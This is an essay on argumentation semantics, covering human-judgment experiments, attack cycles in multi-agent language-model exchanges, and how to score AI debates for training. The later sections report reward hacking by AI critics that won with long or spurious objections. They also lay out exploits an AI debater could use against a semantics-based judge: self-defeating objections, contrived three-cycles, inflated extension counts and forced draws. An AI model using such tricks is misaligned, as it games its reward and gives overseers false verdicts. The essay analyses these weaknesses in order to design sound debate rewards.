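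The last row fits weak admissibility, but a simpler explanation may be that some students rejected the argument in φ's place because its source was old. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, point out that this argument relied on an encyclopedia from 1962, while the other sources dated from 2003 to 2008.

The lead for CF2 is also weakened because a slight majority of the 25 students drew an attack from φ back to δ, which the researchers had not intended. With that attack, φ can defend itself against δ, while δ still has no defence against the witnesses. We then accept φ and reject δ under preferred semantics too, so the 28 answers no longer favour CF2.

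Guillaume and colleagues reply that the semantics predicted the answers better when applied to the intended graph than when applied to each student's own drawing. This suggests that students didn't judge from their drawings, but it doesn't show which attacks they had in mind. On the students' own drawings, CF2 and preferred semantics did almost equally well, at 63.6% and 63.4%.

The 25 students also formed only five groups, and people who have just agreed on an answer together don't provide independent evidence, so I would put little weight on the very small p-values for this comparison.

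### Twelve graphs on a treasure island

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) avoided several of these problems. Cramer and Guillaume asked 61 students to imagine an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. Every argument relied on an islander's word, and every attack was a claim that another islander was untrustworthy. Of the attack types in the table above, this was the one students had most often seen as one-way. The students also saw the graph.

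There were twelve frameworks with 60 arguments in total, and each student judged six frameworks. The students again answered alone, discussed their answers, mostly in groups of three, and then gave a final individual answer.

| Semantics | Correct predictions, all 61 students | Correct predictions, selected 27 students |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
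| Stage2 | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.0% |

Grounded semantics did much better than in the other experiment, perhaps because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever a case looked difficult would match it almost perfectly. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included a worked example in which two islanders accuse each other and the right answer is "undecided" for both.

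To look past this strategy, Cramer and Guillaume excluded 12 students who often contradicted themselves, for instance by accepting both an argument and its attacker, and 22 who never gave a coherent answer that differed from the grounded one. CF2 was clearly the best predictor of the remaining 27 students' answers. Its lead over grounded semantics means little, because Cramer and Guillaume had selected these students for departing from grounded semantics, but its lead over the other semantics is more informative.

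The camera graph was among the twelve. Cramer (2020) reports in *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies* that 67% of the selected students who saw the graph accepted the argument in φ's place and none rejected it. Among all the students who saw the graph, only 3% rejected that argument. These results count against weak admissibility and make it more likely that the old encyclopedia explains the earlier rejections.

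The study also included the barman and waitress graph. Under semi-stable and stage semantics, the three-cycle breaks the tie in the waitress's favour, while CF2 leaves the tie in place. Neither semi-stable nor stage semantics predicted the selected students' answers about any argument in that graph better than CF2 did.

### How SCF2 works

CF2 did worse than its rivals on only one framework, which contained a six-cycle. Cramer and Guillaume called for a semantics that would treat long even cycles as preferred semantics does but otherwise behave like CF2. Cramer and van der Torre proposed one, called *SCF2*, in the same year. To apply it, we delete every self-attacking argument and then follow the CF2 procedure, except that the maximal conflict-free set we choose in each component must also meet an *odd-cycle condition*.

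The condition requires that if neither an argument nor any of its attackers is on an odd cycle, the chosen set contains either that argument or one of its attackers. A stable extension meets this requirement for every argument. SCF2 exempts arguments on odd cycles and the arguments they attack, which is enough to guarantee that every finite framework has an extension.

In the plain six-cycle from a to f, CF2 allows {a, d}, but the condition rules it out because the set contains neither c nor c's only attacker, b. The condition rules out {b, e} and {c, f} in the same way, leaving only the two stable extensions.

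Four of the island frameworks show when this matters. In each, islanders accuse one another in a ring. Two neighbours in the ring also accuse Ivan, and Ivan accuses John.

| Islanders in the ring | Is John's argument justified under preferred semantics? | Under CF2? | Under SCF2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |

In an even ring, each stable extension accepts every second islander, so it includes one of Ivan's two accusers. We therefore reject Ivan and accept John. In an odd ring, we must leave two neighbours unaccepted, and they may be the two who accuse Ivan. CF2 also allows two unaccepted neighbours in the ring of six.

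For that ring, 60% of the selected students' judgments about Ivan and John agreed with SCF2 and 33% with CF2. Only about half of the 27 students saw this framework, the only one of the twelve on which the two semantics differ. Across the whole experiment, SCF2's advantage over CF2 was not statistically significant.

### The principles behind it

Cramer and van der Torre also defend SCF2 without relying on the experiments. They designed it to satisfy directionality, the odd-cycle condition, and a new principle called *irrelevance of necessarily rejected arguments*. Under this last principle, if every extension attacks an argument, deleting that argument shouldn't change the extensions. Their reason is that no rational participant would bring up an argument that everyone has to reject.

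Preferred semantics violates the new principle in another of the island frameworks. Ron accuses Sarah, Sarah accuses Tom, and Tom accuses both of them. Tom can answer Sarah, his only accuser, so under preferred semantics we accept Tom and reject the other two. But if we delete Ron's argument, Sarah and Tom accuse each other and neither has an advantage. So the outcome depends on Ron's argument, even though we reject it.

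In the full framework, Tom also accuses Ursula, and Ursula accuses Vincent. Under preferred, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics, we must therefore accept Vincent's argument. Cramer reports that none of the students accepted it; 72% were undecided and 28% rejected it. Under CF2 and SCF2, Vincent's argument is undecided, because we can accept any one of Ron's, Sarah's and Tom's arguments.

CF2 violates the new principle only because of self-attacking arguments. Suppose Ann accuses Bob and Carol, Bob accuses Carol, and Carol says that neither she nor Ann is reliable. The CF2 extensions are {a} (Ann's argument) and {b} (Bob's), and both attack Carol's argument. If we remove Carol's argument, only Ann's attack on Bob remains, and {b} is no longer an extension. Deleting self-attacking arguments before computing the extensions removes this discrepancy.

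However, SCF2 deletes more than the principle requires. When Bob's self-attacking objection is the only argument against Ann, no extension attacks it, so the principle doesn't apply. SCF2 deletes it anyway, which brings back the pink elephant problem. The experiments provide no evidence on this because none of their frameworks contained a self-attacking argument.

Cramer and van der Torre (2023) show in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* that every part of the definition is necessary. If we drop any one of the deletion, the division into components or the odd-cycle condition, the semantics violates at least one of the three principles.

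SCF2 also removes the apparent need to choose between CF2 and stage2. Stage2 keeps the usual results for even cycles, but when φ and the argument of Ann's accuser attack each other, it justifies φ with three witnesses but not with four. SCF2 justifies φ in neither case. It requires a stable choice only in components without odd cycles, so with three witnesses we can still choose a set that excludes φ. The number of witnesses still matters in some cases, such as John's.

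Like CF2, SCF2 does not require accepted arguments to be defended. Cramer and Guillaume note that in systems such as ASPIC+, semantics of this kind can accept the premises of a deduction without its conclusion. The computational complexity of SCF2 was still an open question in 2023.

### Should a scoring rule follow ordinary judgment?

Rahwan and colleagues want data on human judgment partly because software may have to argue with people or help them evaluate arguments. Such data is useful for a similar reason when scoring a debate for a human judge. If Vincent's argument wins under the rule but no judge would accept it, the judge will either override the rule or defer to a verdict they can't check. Leaving the matter to theorists would still mean relying on human judgment, because their examples also appeal to intuition, usually that of far fewer people.

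But people's judgments can be wrong. Before the group discussions, the most common answer about the camera graph was to reject both φ and δ. But δ is the only argument against φ, so rejecting δ leaves no reason to reject φ. For four of the graph's five arguments, the answers before discussion did not differ significantly from guessing. Discussion brought the answers closer to CF2, perhaps because the students reasoned better together or because some went along with their group. The researchers had also told the students that each set of arguments had one correct answer.

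Judgments also depend on the story. In the graph where two mutual attackers attack a third argument, 83% of students accepted the fourth argument in the 130-student experiment, but only 55% did in the island experiment. A rule that uses only the graph can't match both results.

The island data are not an independent test of SCF2, because the six-cycle result helped to motivate the proposal. Cramer and van der Torre called the evidence preliminary in 2019 and asked for further experiments. The papers from 2022 and 2023 analyse the same two groups of students, so they aren't replications.

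The experiments also can't show whether people regard a circular dispute as a choice between positions or as a failure to establish any, because the answer "undecided" fits both views. A student who ticks it for the witnesses in a three-cycle could mean that we can't defend any of them, as under preferred semantics, or that we can choose any one of them, as under CF2.

These results are more useful for finding verdicts that need explaining than for deciding which verdicts are correct. If students still rejected Vincent's argument after someone had explained Tom's defence, that would be a stronger objection to preferred semantics than their unaided answers are. A rule that only predicted what judges already think would be little more useful than asking them, and it would repeat their mistakes in the circular debates where they most need help.

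## Attack cycles in exchanges between language models

We have to turn the transcript of a debate between language models into a graph before we can apply any semantics. Whether that graph contains a cycle depends partly on what the models said and partly on how we record the attacks.

### When a transcript contains a cycle

If we treat each turn as one argument and record an attack only when a turn replies to an earlier one, the graph has no cycles, because every attack points to an earlier turn. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics therefore all accept the same arguments.

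That answer needn't be a good one. If each turn attacks only the turn before it, whoever speaks last wins.

Cycles appear once an earlier statement can also attack a later one. In the Holland Park example, only Jan's report is a reply, but it and our sighting of John contradict each other regardless of which came first. If we identify attacks by content, each statement therefore attacks the other, forming a two-cycle. An undercut, such as the later objection that Jan is lying, still attacks in only one direction.

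Repetition can also create a cycle. Suppose a debater makes a claim, the opponent objects, and the debater answers by restating the claim. If we treat the three turns as separate arguments, they form a chain of attacks that the debater wins. If we count the restatement as the original claim, the claim and the objection attack each other. Merging the restatement with the claim seems fairer, since repeating a claim doesn't add support for it.

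Some systems rule out cycles by design. In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five agents with different concerns, such as safety or efficiency, negotiated software requirements in pairs for up to three rounds. A critique attacks the proposal it objects to, and a revised proposal attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers, so every attack runs from a later statement to an earlier one.

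Cheng and colleagues ran the system three times on each of five projects, using GPT-4o mini. The graphs had 20.4 arguments and 9.2 attacks on average, and none had a cycle. On each graph, grounded and preferred semantics accepted the same arguments, 12.4 on average. Dung's theorem guarantees this agreement for graphs without cycles, so the agreement doesn't show that models seldom argue in circles.

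*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) avoids cycles by arranging arguments in a tree. Agents argue from the viewpoints of the people in a recorded debate, and each new argument supports or attacks one argument on the level above. On 2,186 questions about how debates and discussions ended, the method was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the same language model answering directly. However, the method starts from a separate model's estimate of the answer. With a neutral starting point it scored 74.8%, so the arguments alone added only 0.4 percentage points.

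### Agents that criticise one another

ArgRE also has an optional round that can create cycles. When requirements from two separate negotiations compete for a scarce resource such as computing power, the two agents responsible criticise each other's accepted proposals. Cheng and colleagues report that this round added one or two mutual attacks per project.

| Average over five projects | Pairwise negotiation only | With the extra round |
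|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Attacks | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Accepted under grounded semantics | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Accepted under preferred semantics | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Regulatory clauses met, grounded | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Regulatory clauses met, preferred | 84.7% | 86.2% |

The two semantics differ in the expected direction, since only preferred semantics accepts one of two arguments that attack each other. But the figures for the extra round can't all be right. Each attack has only one target, so 10.6 attacks leave at least 11.2 of the 21.8 arguments unattacked. Grounded semantics accepts every unattacked argument, yet the reported average is 9.6 accepted arguments. The same problem occurs in all five projects, so I wouldn't rely on the size of the difference between the two semantics.

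In a self-driving car project, the efficiency agent proposed a fast processing path and the agent responsible for energy use proposed a limit on power. Under grounded semantics, the system accepted neither and flagged the conflict for a person to review. Under preferred semantics, it kept the fast path and put off the power limit.

ArgRE chooses between preferred extensions by weighting each argument according to its agent's concern and picking the extension with the highest total weight. In four of the five projects all the weights were equal, so this rule picks the extension with the most arguments. An agent could therefore improve its chances by making more arguments.

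*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports a complete mutual attack in a smaller demonstration. Three agents receive the same eight observations about a business client. One agent looks after the relationship with the client, another looks after risk, and the third looks after finances. When a user asks a question, each agent proposes an answer and may attack any other proposal it thinks would mislead the user. Because all the proposals come before the attacks, two agents can easily attack each other. A program then computes the grounded extension.

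Four questions produced graphs with zero, two, three and six attacks. When the user asked about the current risk from the client, the risk agent attacked both other proposals and the finance agent attacked the relationship agent's proposal. No agent attacked the risk agent's proposal, so the system chose it.

When the user asked how to prepare for a quarterly review, each of the three agents attacked the other two agents' proposals. The grounded extension was empty, and each proposal was a preferred extension on its own, as with the three rival answers about the anonymous letter. The system showed the user all three recommendations, with a note that choosing between them required knowing the team's priorities.

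This seems more honest than picking a winner, but a team could follow all three recommendations, which were to repair the partnership, fix compliance problems and recover profit margins. The agents disagreed about what mattered most, and the graph represents that disagreement the same way it would represent a contradiction.

The size of the grounded extension can also be misleading. Sadowski and Chudziak's system treats a single accepted proposal as the winner. If two agents attack each other and nobody attacks the third, only the third agent's proposal is accepted, so it would win without having defeated anything. An empty extension is ambiguous because it can also come from a one-way three-cycle, in which no proposal can be defended. Sadowski and Chudziak present their work as a proof of concept and don't claim that it improves decisions.

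### Comparing every statement with every other

The most thorough way to identify attacks from the arguments' content is to check every pair in both directions. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to score how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others, from 0 to 1. A debate with 20 arguments requires 380 scores. Contradiction is symmetrical, so many pairs presumably attack each other.

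The method turns these scores into a ranking. Let W_ij be how strongly argument i attacks argument j, and let D_kj be how strongly k defends j by attacking j's attackers. Misra and colleagues calculate D by multiplying the matrix W by itself. Each argument starts with strength 1, and a program repeatedly moves its strength s_j towards

(1 + β Σ_k D_kj s_k) / (1 + α Σ_i W_ij s_i)

until the strengths stop changing. Strong attackers make the denominator larger and strong defenders make the numerator larger. The main experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.6.

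If two arguments attack each other with strength 1, each also defends itself, and both end up with a strength of about 0.82. If one attack has strength 1 and the other 0.8, the arguments end up with strengths of about 0.93 and 0.69. A small difference between two scores therefore gives a clear ranking, even when we might prefer to call the dispute unresolved.

The ranking depends much less on which model does the scoring with Misra and colleagues' method than when models read a debate and rank the arguments directly. They measured agreement between models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged about 0.62 with their method. With direct ranking, it was 0.34 for arguments written independently and 0.31 for ten-turn debates.

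Misra and colleagues also gave the models a definition to use when ranking directly, under which an argument is structurally sufficient if something attacks each of its attackers. Agreement rose to 0.39 for independent arguments but fell to 0.06 for the ten-turn debates. Every argument in a plain cycle meets this definition, as do most arguments in a dense graph, so the models may have had little basis for ranking them.

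Agreement between models doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Misra and colleagues say their scores measure neither truth nor persuasiveness, and they found little correlation between the scores and people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. Their proof that the calculation converges to a unique answer covers only small values of α and β. With α = 1, the proof requires the total strength of the attacks on each argument to be at most 0.25, which a single strong attack would exceed.

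Han and colleagues compare pairs too, but they convert every contradiction into a one-way attack. In their fact-checking method, one model identifies contradictions between retrieved passages and another scores each passage's credibility. The more credible passage always attacks the less credible one, so the attacks cannot form a cycle.

If two passages are equally credible, neither attacks the other. This avoids a cycle, but the graph then doesn't show that the passages contradict each other, and grounded semantics accepts both unless something else attacks them. In the Nixon example, also a tie, the two arguments attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither.

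A final model receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a note of which ones grounded semantics accepts. With ten passages per question, adding the scores and the note to the passages raised accuracy on one dataset from 78.2% to 80.3%. On two other datasets, adding them slightly lowered accuracy, unless Han and colleagues did so only for questions where grounded semantics rejected at least one passage. Grounded semantics accepted every passage for 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset.

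### Can models work out which arguments stand?

Once we have a graph, a program can compute the grounded extension quickly and exactly. A model's own ability to compute it matters when the model judges a debate without such a program.

The benchmark by Deveci and colleagues tests this on formal theories with cycles. In one task, a model must label several claims as justified, overruled or undecided under grounded semantics. Every problem includes at least one undecided claim, which in a finite framework requires a cycle. Another task covers several semantics and includes theories that have no stable extension and so must contain an odd cycle.

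| Model | All grounded labels correct | Partial score for the same task | All answers correct across several semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 61.7% | 97.1 | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 35.8% | 88.7 | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 34.2% | 89.7 | 15.8% |

The models usually labelled most claims correctly but often made at least one mistake. Mistakes were associated with long chains of reasoning and with undecided claims, so models are likely to make mistakes on unresolved cycles. A single mistake may change who wins a debate. The benchmark has not been run on Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models can do.

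Deveci and colleagues used the benchmark's scores to train a small Qwen model. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on six tasks that involve changing a theory, as a debater does, for example by adding an argument that defeats a given claim. On the six analysis tasks, which are closer to a judge's work and include working out the status of claims, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

Li and colleagues (2026), whom Deveci and colleagues cite, train models directly on abstract frameworks. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that such training helps models resolve conflicts.

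Older models did poorly on debates in ordinary language, even without cycles. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on debates from an online debate encyclopedia and the play *Twelve Angry Men*. All the debates had acyclic argument graphs, but the models saw only the text. They ranked the arguments, and the paper compared their rankings with those from a graded semantics that takes both attacks and support into account.

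With simple instructions, the average rank correlation was only 0.11 on both sources. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 for the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 for the play. The task was difficult partly because the models had to find the attacks themselves.

### Missed and invented attacks

If the attack graph is wrong, even an exact calculation can give the wrong answer. Cycles are especially sensitive to such errors because a single attack can be all that keeps a dispute unresolved.

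| Actual attacks | What we record | Correct grounded extension | Grounded extension we get |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b attack each other | only a attacks b | ∅ | {a} |
| a and b attack each other | no attacks | ∅ | {a, b} |
| a attacks b | a and b attack each other | {a} | ∅ |
| a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | the same, without c's attack on a | ∅ | {a, c} |

Sanayei and colleagues measured how often models make such mistakes by asking them to list the attacks and supports in each debate. When given one worked example, the models found 63% of the actual relations in the play on average, and 56% of the relations they listed were correct. A relation counted as correct only if the model identified both arguments, the direction, and the type (attack or support).

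If a model had a 63% chance of finding each arrow of a mutual attack, independently of the other, it would find both arrows 40% of the time and only one 47% of the time, so it would be more likely to report a winner than a tie. This is only an illustration, because the debates contained no mutual attacks and the two errors may not be independent. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

Errors that favour one side would be worse than random ones. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments in each debate without changing the graph, Llama 3's rank correlation for the play, with several worked examples in the prompt, fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The model had evidently been relying on the order of the conversation. If a model finds attacks in the same way, it may notice that a reply attacks an earlier statement but miss that the earlier statement also attacks the reply. The later speaker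 would then be scored as winning when the two statements attack each other.

A stricter standard for recording attacks avoids false ones but misses more real ones. ArgRE can use a model to look for conflicts between separate negotiations, and it records only those above a chosen confidence threshold. At the threshold of 0.85 used in the main experiments, it recorded none. At 0.50, it recorded 18 attacks in the self-driving car project, and about a third of the arguments were then part of a cycle. Whether cycles appeared in these negotiations therefore depended on the threshold Cheng and colleagues chose.

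A single attack can also change the outcome when there is no cycle. In Cheng and colleagues' main example, the safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to combine sensor data, and the efficiency agent objects that the limit must be 30 milliseconds. After two revisions, they agree on a design with a fast path and a slower one. In the graph, this final version attacks the version just before it but not the original proposal, so grounded semantics accepts both the final version and the original 500-millisecond proposal.

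That result also depends on an attack from the efficiency agent's final statement of agreement to its own first objection. Without that attack, we would accept the objection and reject the original proposal. Cheng and colleagues defend keeping the original proposal as a record of what the safety agent wanted, and a later step merges it with the final version. But a reader who saw only the accepted set could think the original limit still applied.

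Misra and colleagues ask about each direction of attack separately, so the model must answer for both directions of a possible mutual attack. The answers can still be wrong, and the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments, from 380 for 20 arguments to 1,560 for 40.

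## Scoring a circular debate between two AI systems

Suppose we have an accurate graph of a debate and want to use it to reward the debaters. A semantics returns sets of arguments, but training requires a number for each side. Mistakes also do more harm in training, because a wrong verdict misleads whoever reads it and, when used as a reward, also teaches the debaters to argue the same way again.

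### What the reward has to do

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for training AI systems by debate. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.) First, no dishonest answer should earn more than an honest one when both debaters play their best strategies. Second, this should also hold for debaters with realistic computing power. It follows that the score in a circular debate should favour a side only if something in the debate supports that side, and that a debater shouldn't gain from a move that gives the judge no information.

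Experiments with AI debaters show how easily a reward can fail on the last point. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both sides in debates about mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgments serve as another's reward.) One side solved the problem, the other criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. If the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r. The judge favoured length, so in early runs the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate.

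Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also report that critics in a similar study by Wells and colleagues learned to win with spurious objections.

Speaking order can also affect the verdict, as earlier work suggested that judges favour the second speaker. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised their human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but in most settings weaker AI judges did not improve by a comparable amount.

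Length and speaking order don't affect the verdict a semantics gives, as long as the graph is right. But each semantics has its own weaknesses, and debaters in training can find them by trial and error.

### A worthless objection that breaks a tie

Two AI systems debate whether it is safe to run a command twice. The first defends answer A, that it is safe, because the manual says so. The second defends answer B, that it is unsafe, because a test run crashed. The manual may be out of date, and the crash may have had another cause. We have no reason to prefer either answer, and each attacks the other.

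The second debater then adds an objection, s, that we should reject every claim that doesn't rest on a test. This attacks A, which rests on the manual, but not B. But s doesn't rest on a test either, so it also attacks itself.

| Semantics | A and B alone | After s | If B also attacks s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Ideal | ∅ | {B} | {B} |
| Preferred, semi-stable | {A}, {B} | {B} | {B} |
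| Stage, stage2 | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} | {B} |
| CF2, weakly preferred | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |

This is the same graph as in the example of the barman, the waitress and Bob, but here a debater has built it on purpose. Preferred, semi-stable and ideal semantics accept B because A has no defence against s, even though nobody has learned anything about the command.

In the last column, B's debater also refutes s. The range of {B} now includes s and the range of {A} doesn't, so stage and stage2 accept only B as well. Under these rules, a debater can win by inventing a bad argument and refuting it. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) uses the last column's graph in a proof about stage semantics.

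A's debater can restore the tie by pointing out that s fails its own test, but this uses up a turn, and B's debater can then invent another objection. It is easier for A's debater to copy the trick by adding a self-defeating objection to B, in which case neither answer is admissible and preferred semantics accepts nothing.

Suppose a debater's reward is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Using the trick raises the reward from ½ to 1 if the opponent hasn't used it, and from 0 to ½ if the opponent has. Because the trick helps in both cases, we should expect training to teach it to both sides. This prediction follows from the definitions. Kenton and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because they used a language model as the judge.

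### A cheap exploit for every rule

The other semantics have weaknesses too. I derived the exploits in this table from the definitions, not from experiments with AI debaters.

| Semantics | What the debater adds | New arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, semi-stable, ideal | a self-defeating objection to the opponent's answer | 1 | a tie becomes a win |
| Semi-stable, stage | an unrelated three-cycle, one member of which the debater's own answer attacks | 3 | a tie becomes a win |
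| CF2 | a three-cycle whose members all attack the opponent's answer | 3 | a loss becomes a win |
| Weakly preferred | two arguments that form a three-cycle with the opponent's objection | 2 | a loss becomes a draw |
| Grounded | a flat contradiction of the opponent's winning argument | 1 | a loss becomes a draw |

In the second row, a single self-attacking argument would work as well as the three-cycle, but a judge can easily delete self-attacking arguments, which would leave the three-cycle in place.

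The CF2 exploit is the most powerful. Suppose A has refuted B and nothing opposes A. If B's debater then attacks A with a three-cycle, under CF2 we must reject A and accept B, just as we rejected the technician's claim and accepted the camera's recording. Two objections that contradict each other have the same effect with one argument fewer, and they also work under preferred, stage and weakly preferred semantics. Using them is legitimate if one of the two has to be right, because then A is wrong.

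Weak admissibility ignores s, but it can also ignore a sound objection. Suppose the software's maintainer says that the manual describes an older version. This objection, z, attacks A, so B wins. A's debater then claims both that a server log shows someone else wrote the maintainer's message (y) and that server logs are unreliable, because the manual says so (x).

Now y attacks z and x attacks y. Since x relies on the manual, z attacks x, which completes a three-cycle. No weakly admissible set contains z any more, so A and B are tied again, even if the maintainer did write the message. This is the getaway car graph, with z in Carol's place. B is also no longer justified under CF2. Preferred semantics still accepts B, which is the right result if z is sound.

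### Verdicts that change when debaters add arguments

Kampik and Nieves borrow a test from economics that detects some of these tricks. If a customer prefers juice to tea, offering her a doughnut that she doesn't take shouldn't make her choose tea. Real shoppers fail this test. In a study Kampik and Nieves cite, a shop sold two brands of baked beans in cans of the same size, and the cheaper brand had 19% of sales. The shop then added a smaller can of that brand at the same price as the original. Hardly anyone bought the smaller can, but the original's share rose to 33%.

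The objection s works like the smaller can. Nobody accepts it, but it changes the choice between A and B.

The formal test, *weak reference independence*, applies when debaters add arguments without adding attacks among the old ones. For every earlier extension, some later extension must be identical to it or contain a new argument. Preferred semantics fails in our example because, after s is added, no extension is identical to {A} or contains a new argument. Kampik and Nieves prove that, of the semantics they examine, only CF2 and *naive semantics* pass. Naive semantics returns every maximal conflict-free set and so ignores the direction of attacks. They note that the semantics based on weak admissibility also fail.

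CF2 passes the test but is still vulnerable to a three-cycle aimed at A. It passes because each later extension contains a member of the cycle, which is a new argument.

Kampik and Nieves also describe a dishonest adviser. A decision-maker shares a graph, and the adviser claims to be only adding options, but the additions include a three-cycle that overturns the verdict on one of the original arguments. The decision-maker can catch this by looking for new cycles and comparing the verdicts on the original arguments before and after the additions. A debate judge could make the same comparison after every turn.

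Kampik's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) compares this test with *weak cautious monotony*, which requires that if no new argument attacks an accepted set, some later extension still contains that set. Preferred and grounded semantics pass this second test, while stage and CF2 semantics fail it. In Kampik's overview, only naive semantics passes both.

The overview also lists ideal semantics as passing the second test, but the getaway car example seems to be a counterexample. With three witnesses, the ideal extension is {φ2}. If someone new discredits Carol, φ1 becomes defensible and φ2 drops out of the extension, although the new argument doesn't attack φ2. Dropping φ2 is sensible because the case for a red car has improved. A verdict that changes after new arguments is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

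*Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) shows how much the choice of semantics can matter. In its example, three managers discuss proposals a, b and c using one graph, which includes two self-attacking arguments. Stage semantics accepts all three proposals, preferred semantics accepts b and c, and grounded semantics accepts none. If another self-attacking argument is added that attacks b and c, preferred semantics accepts nothing.

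One repair is to keep the earlier verdict. Suppose a attacks b, so we accept a. Then a new argument c attacks a, and b attacks c, which closes a three-cycle. Kampik adds an artificial argument that attacks c, so we accept a again. In a debate, this would favour whoever was ahead before the cycle closed, and it would reject c even if c were a sound objection to a.

### Forbidding debaters to contradict themselves

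The judge of a two-sided debate knows who made each argument, even though the graph doesn't record it. We could therefore require each debater's arguments to be conflict-free. The tenability games of Andrews and colleagues impose this requirement on both players. Under this rule, B's debater would have to withdraw s. The rule also blocks every three-cycle in the table of exploits, because the debater who builds each one has to make at least two arguments that conflict.

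If no argument attacks its own side, every attack goes from one side to the other. A cycle must cross between the sides an even number of times to return to its start, so it contains an even number of attacks. In a two-sided debate, odd cycles and self-attacks therefore arise only when a debater contradicts themselves.

The choice of semantics then matters much less. Without odd cycles, preferred, stable, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics all return the same extensions, though CF2 can still differ on long even cycles. We can also find the winner quickly:

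1. Start with all of one debater's arguments.
2. Strike out any argument with an attacker that the remaining arguments don't attack, and repeat until nothing changes. What remains is the largest case that this debater can defend.
3. Do the same for the other debater.
4. A debater wins if their answer is in their own case and nothing in the opponent's case attacks it.

In our example, this leaves A and B tied. If B's debater adds a sound objection that A's debater can't answer, B wins.

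The rule has drawbacks. A critic may want to adopt the opponent's premises to show that they lead to a contradiction, as in the pink elephant example. We would have to count those premises as the opponent's, so someone would have to decide whether the critic asserted them or only borrowed them. A debater may also want to argue in the alternative, such as by claiming that the command ran only once and that, if it ran twice, it did no harm.

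Enforcing the rule means comparing all of a debater's statements with one another, but many protocols save effort by following only one branch of the debate. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could then define a term differently in different branches without anyone noticing. The rule also doesn't resolve genuine ties, so we still need a way to score them.

### From several extensions to one score

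We could pick an extension at random. If the extensions are {A} and {B}, each side wins half the time, so the average reward is the same as if we gave each side ½ for every tie. But random rewards are noisier. Kenton and colleagues reduced noise by asking their judge eight times and averaging the votes, so a 6–2 split earned the two sides 0.75 and 0.25. Giving each side ½ also avoids naming a winner without a reason, which matters if anyone later uses the verdicts as labels for true and false answers.

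Another possibility is to count the extensions that favour each side, but this isn't neutral, because the score depends on how the extensions are weighted. In the getaway car case with three witnesses, three of CF2's five extensions contain φ2 (the car was blue) and two contain φ1 (it was red), so the score is 60% to 40%. If we instead give each choice of witnesses equal weight and split that weight equally between the colours the choice allows, φ2 gets 67%.

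| Witnesses in the cycle | CF2 extensions | Share containing φ2 | φ2's share if each choice of witnesses counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 8 | 63% | 70% |

The graph doesn't determine which way of counting is right. Counting also makes the score depend on the number of witnesses, which CF2 was designed to avoid.

A debater can also inflate the count. B's debater could offer nine incompatible versions of B, each with a different cause for the crash. If A and the nine versions all attack one another, there are ten extensions, and nine of them favour B's side. Forbidding debaters from contradicting themselves would stop this, but the two ways of counting would still disagree.

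We could also add another round of debate. The evidence from AI debaters on this is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttal rounds, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. But they didn't train the debaters, and neither study used the extra round to address a cycle.

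An extra round can settle a cycle only if it adds an attack from outside the cycle or shows that a recorded attack was a mistake. Asking both sides to "respond" is likely to produce the same claims again. It is better to ask a specific question, such as whether the test used the version that the manual describes. If neither side knows, the debate is still tied.

### The debater who prefers a draw

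Suppose a debater would win with probability p if the debate were settled, and a draw scores w. The debater gains from forcing a draw whenever w is greater than p. If a draw scores ½, the weaker debater always has this incentive. Forcing a draw can be easy, since a flat contradiction is often enough.

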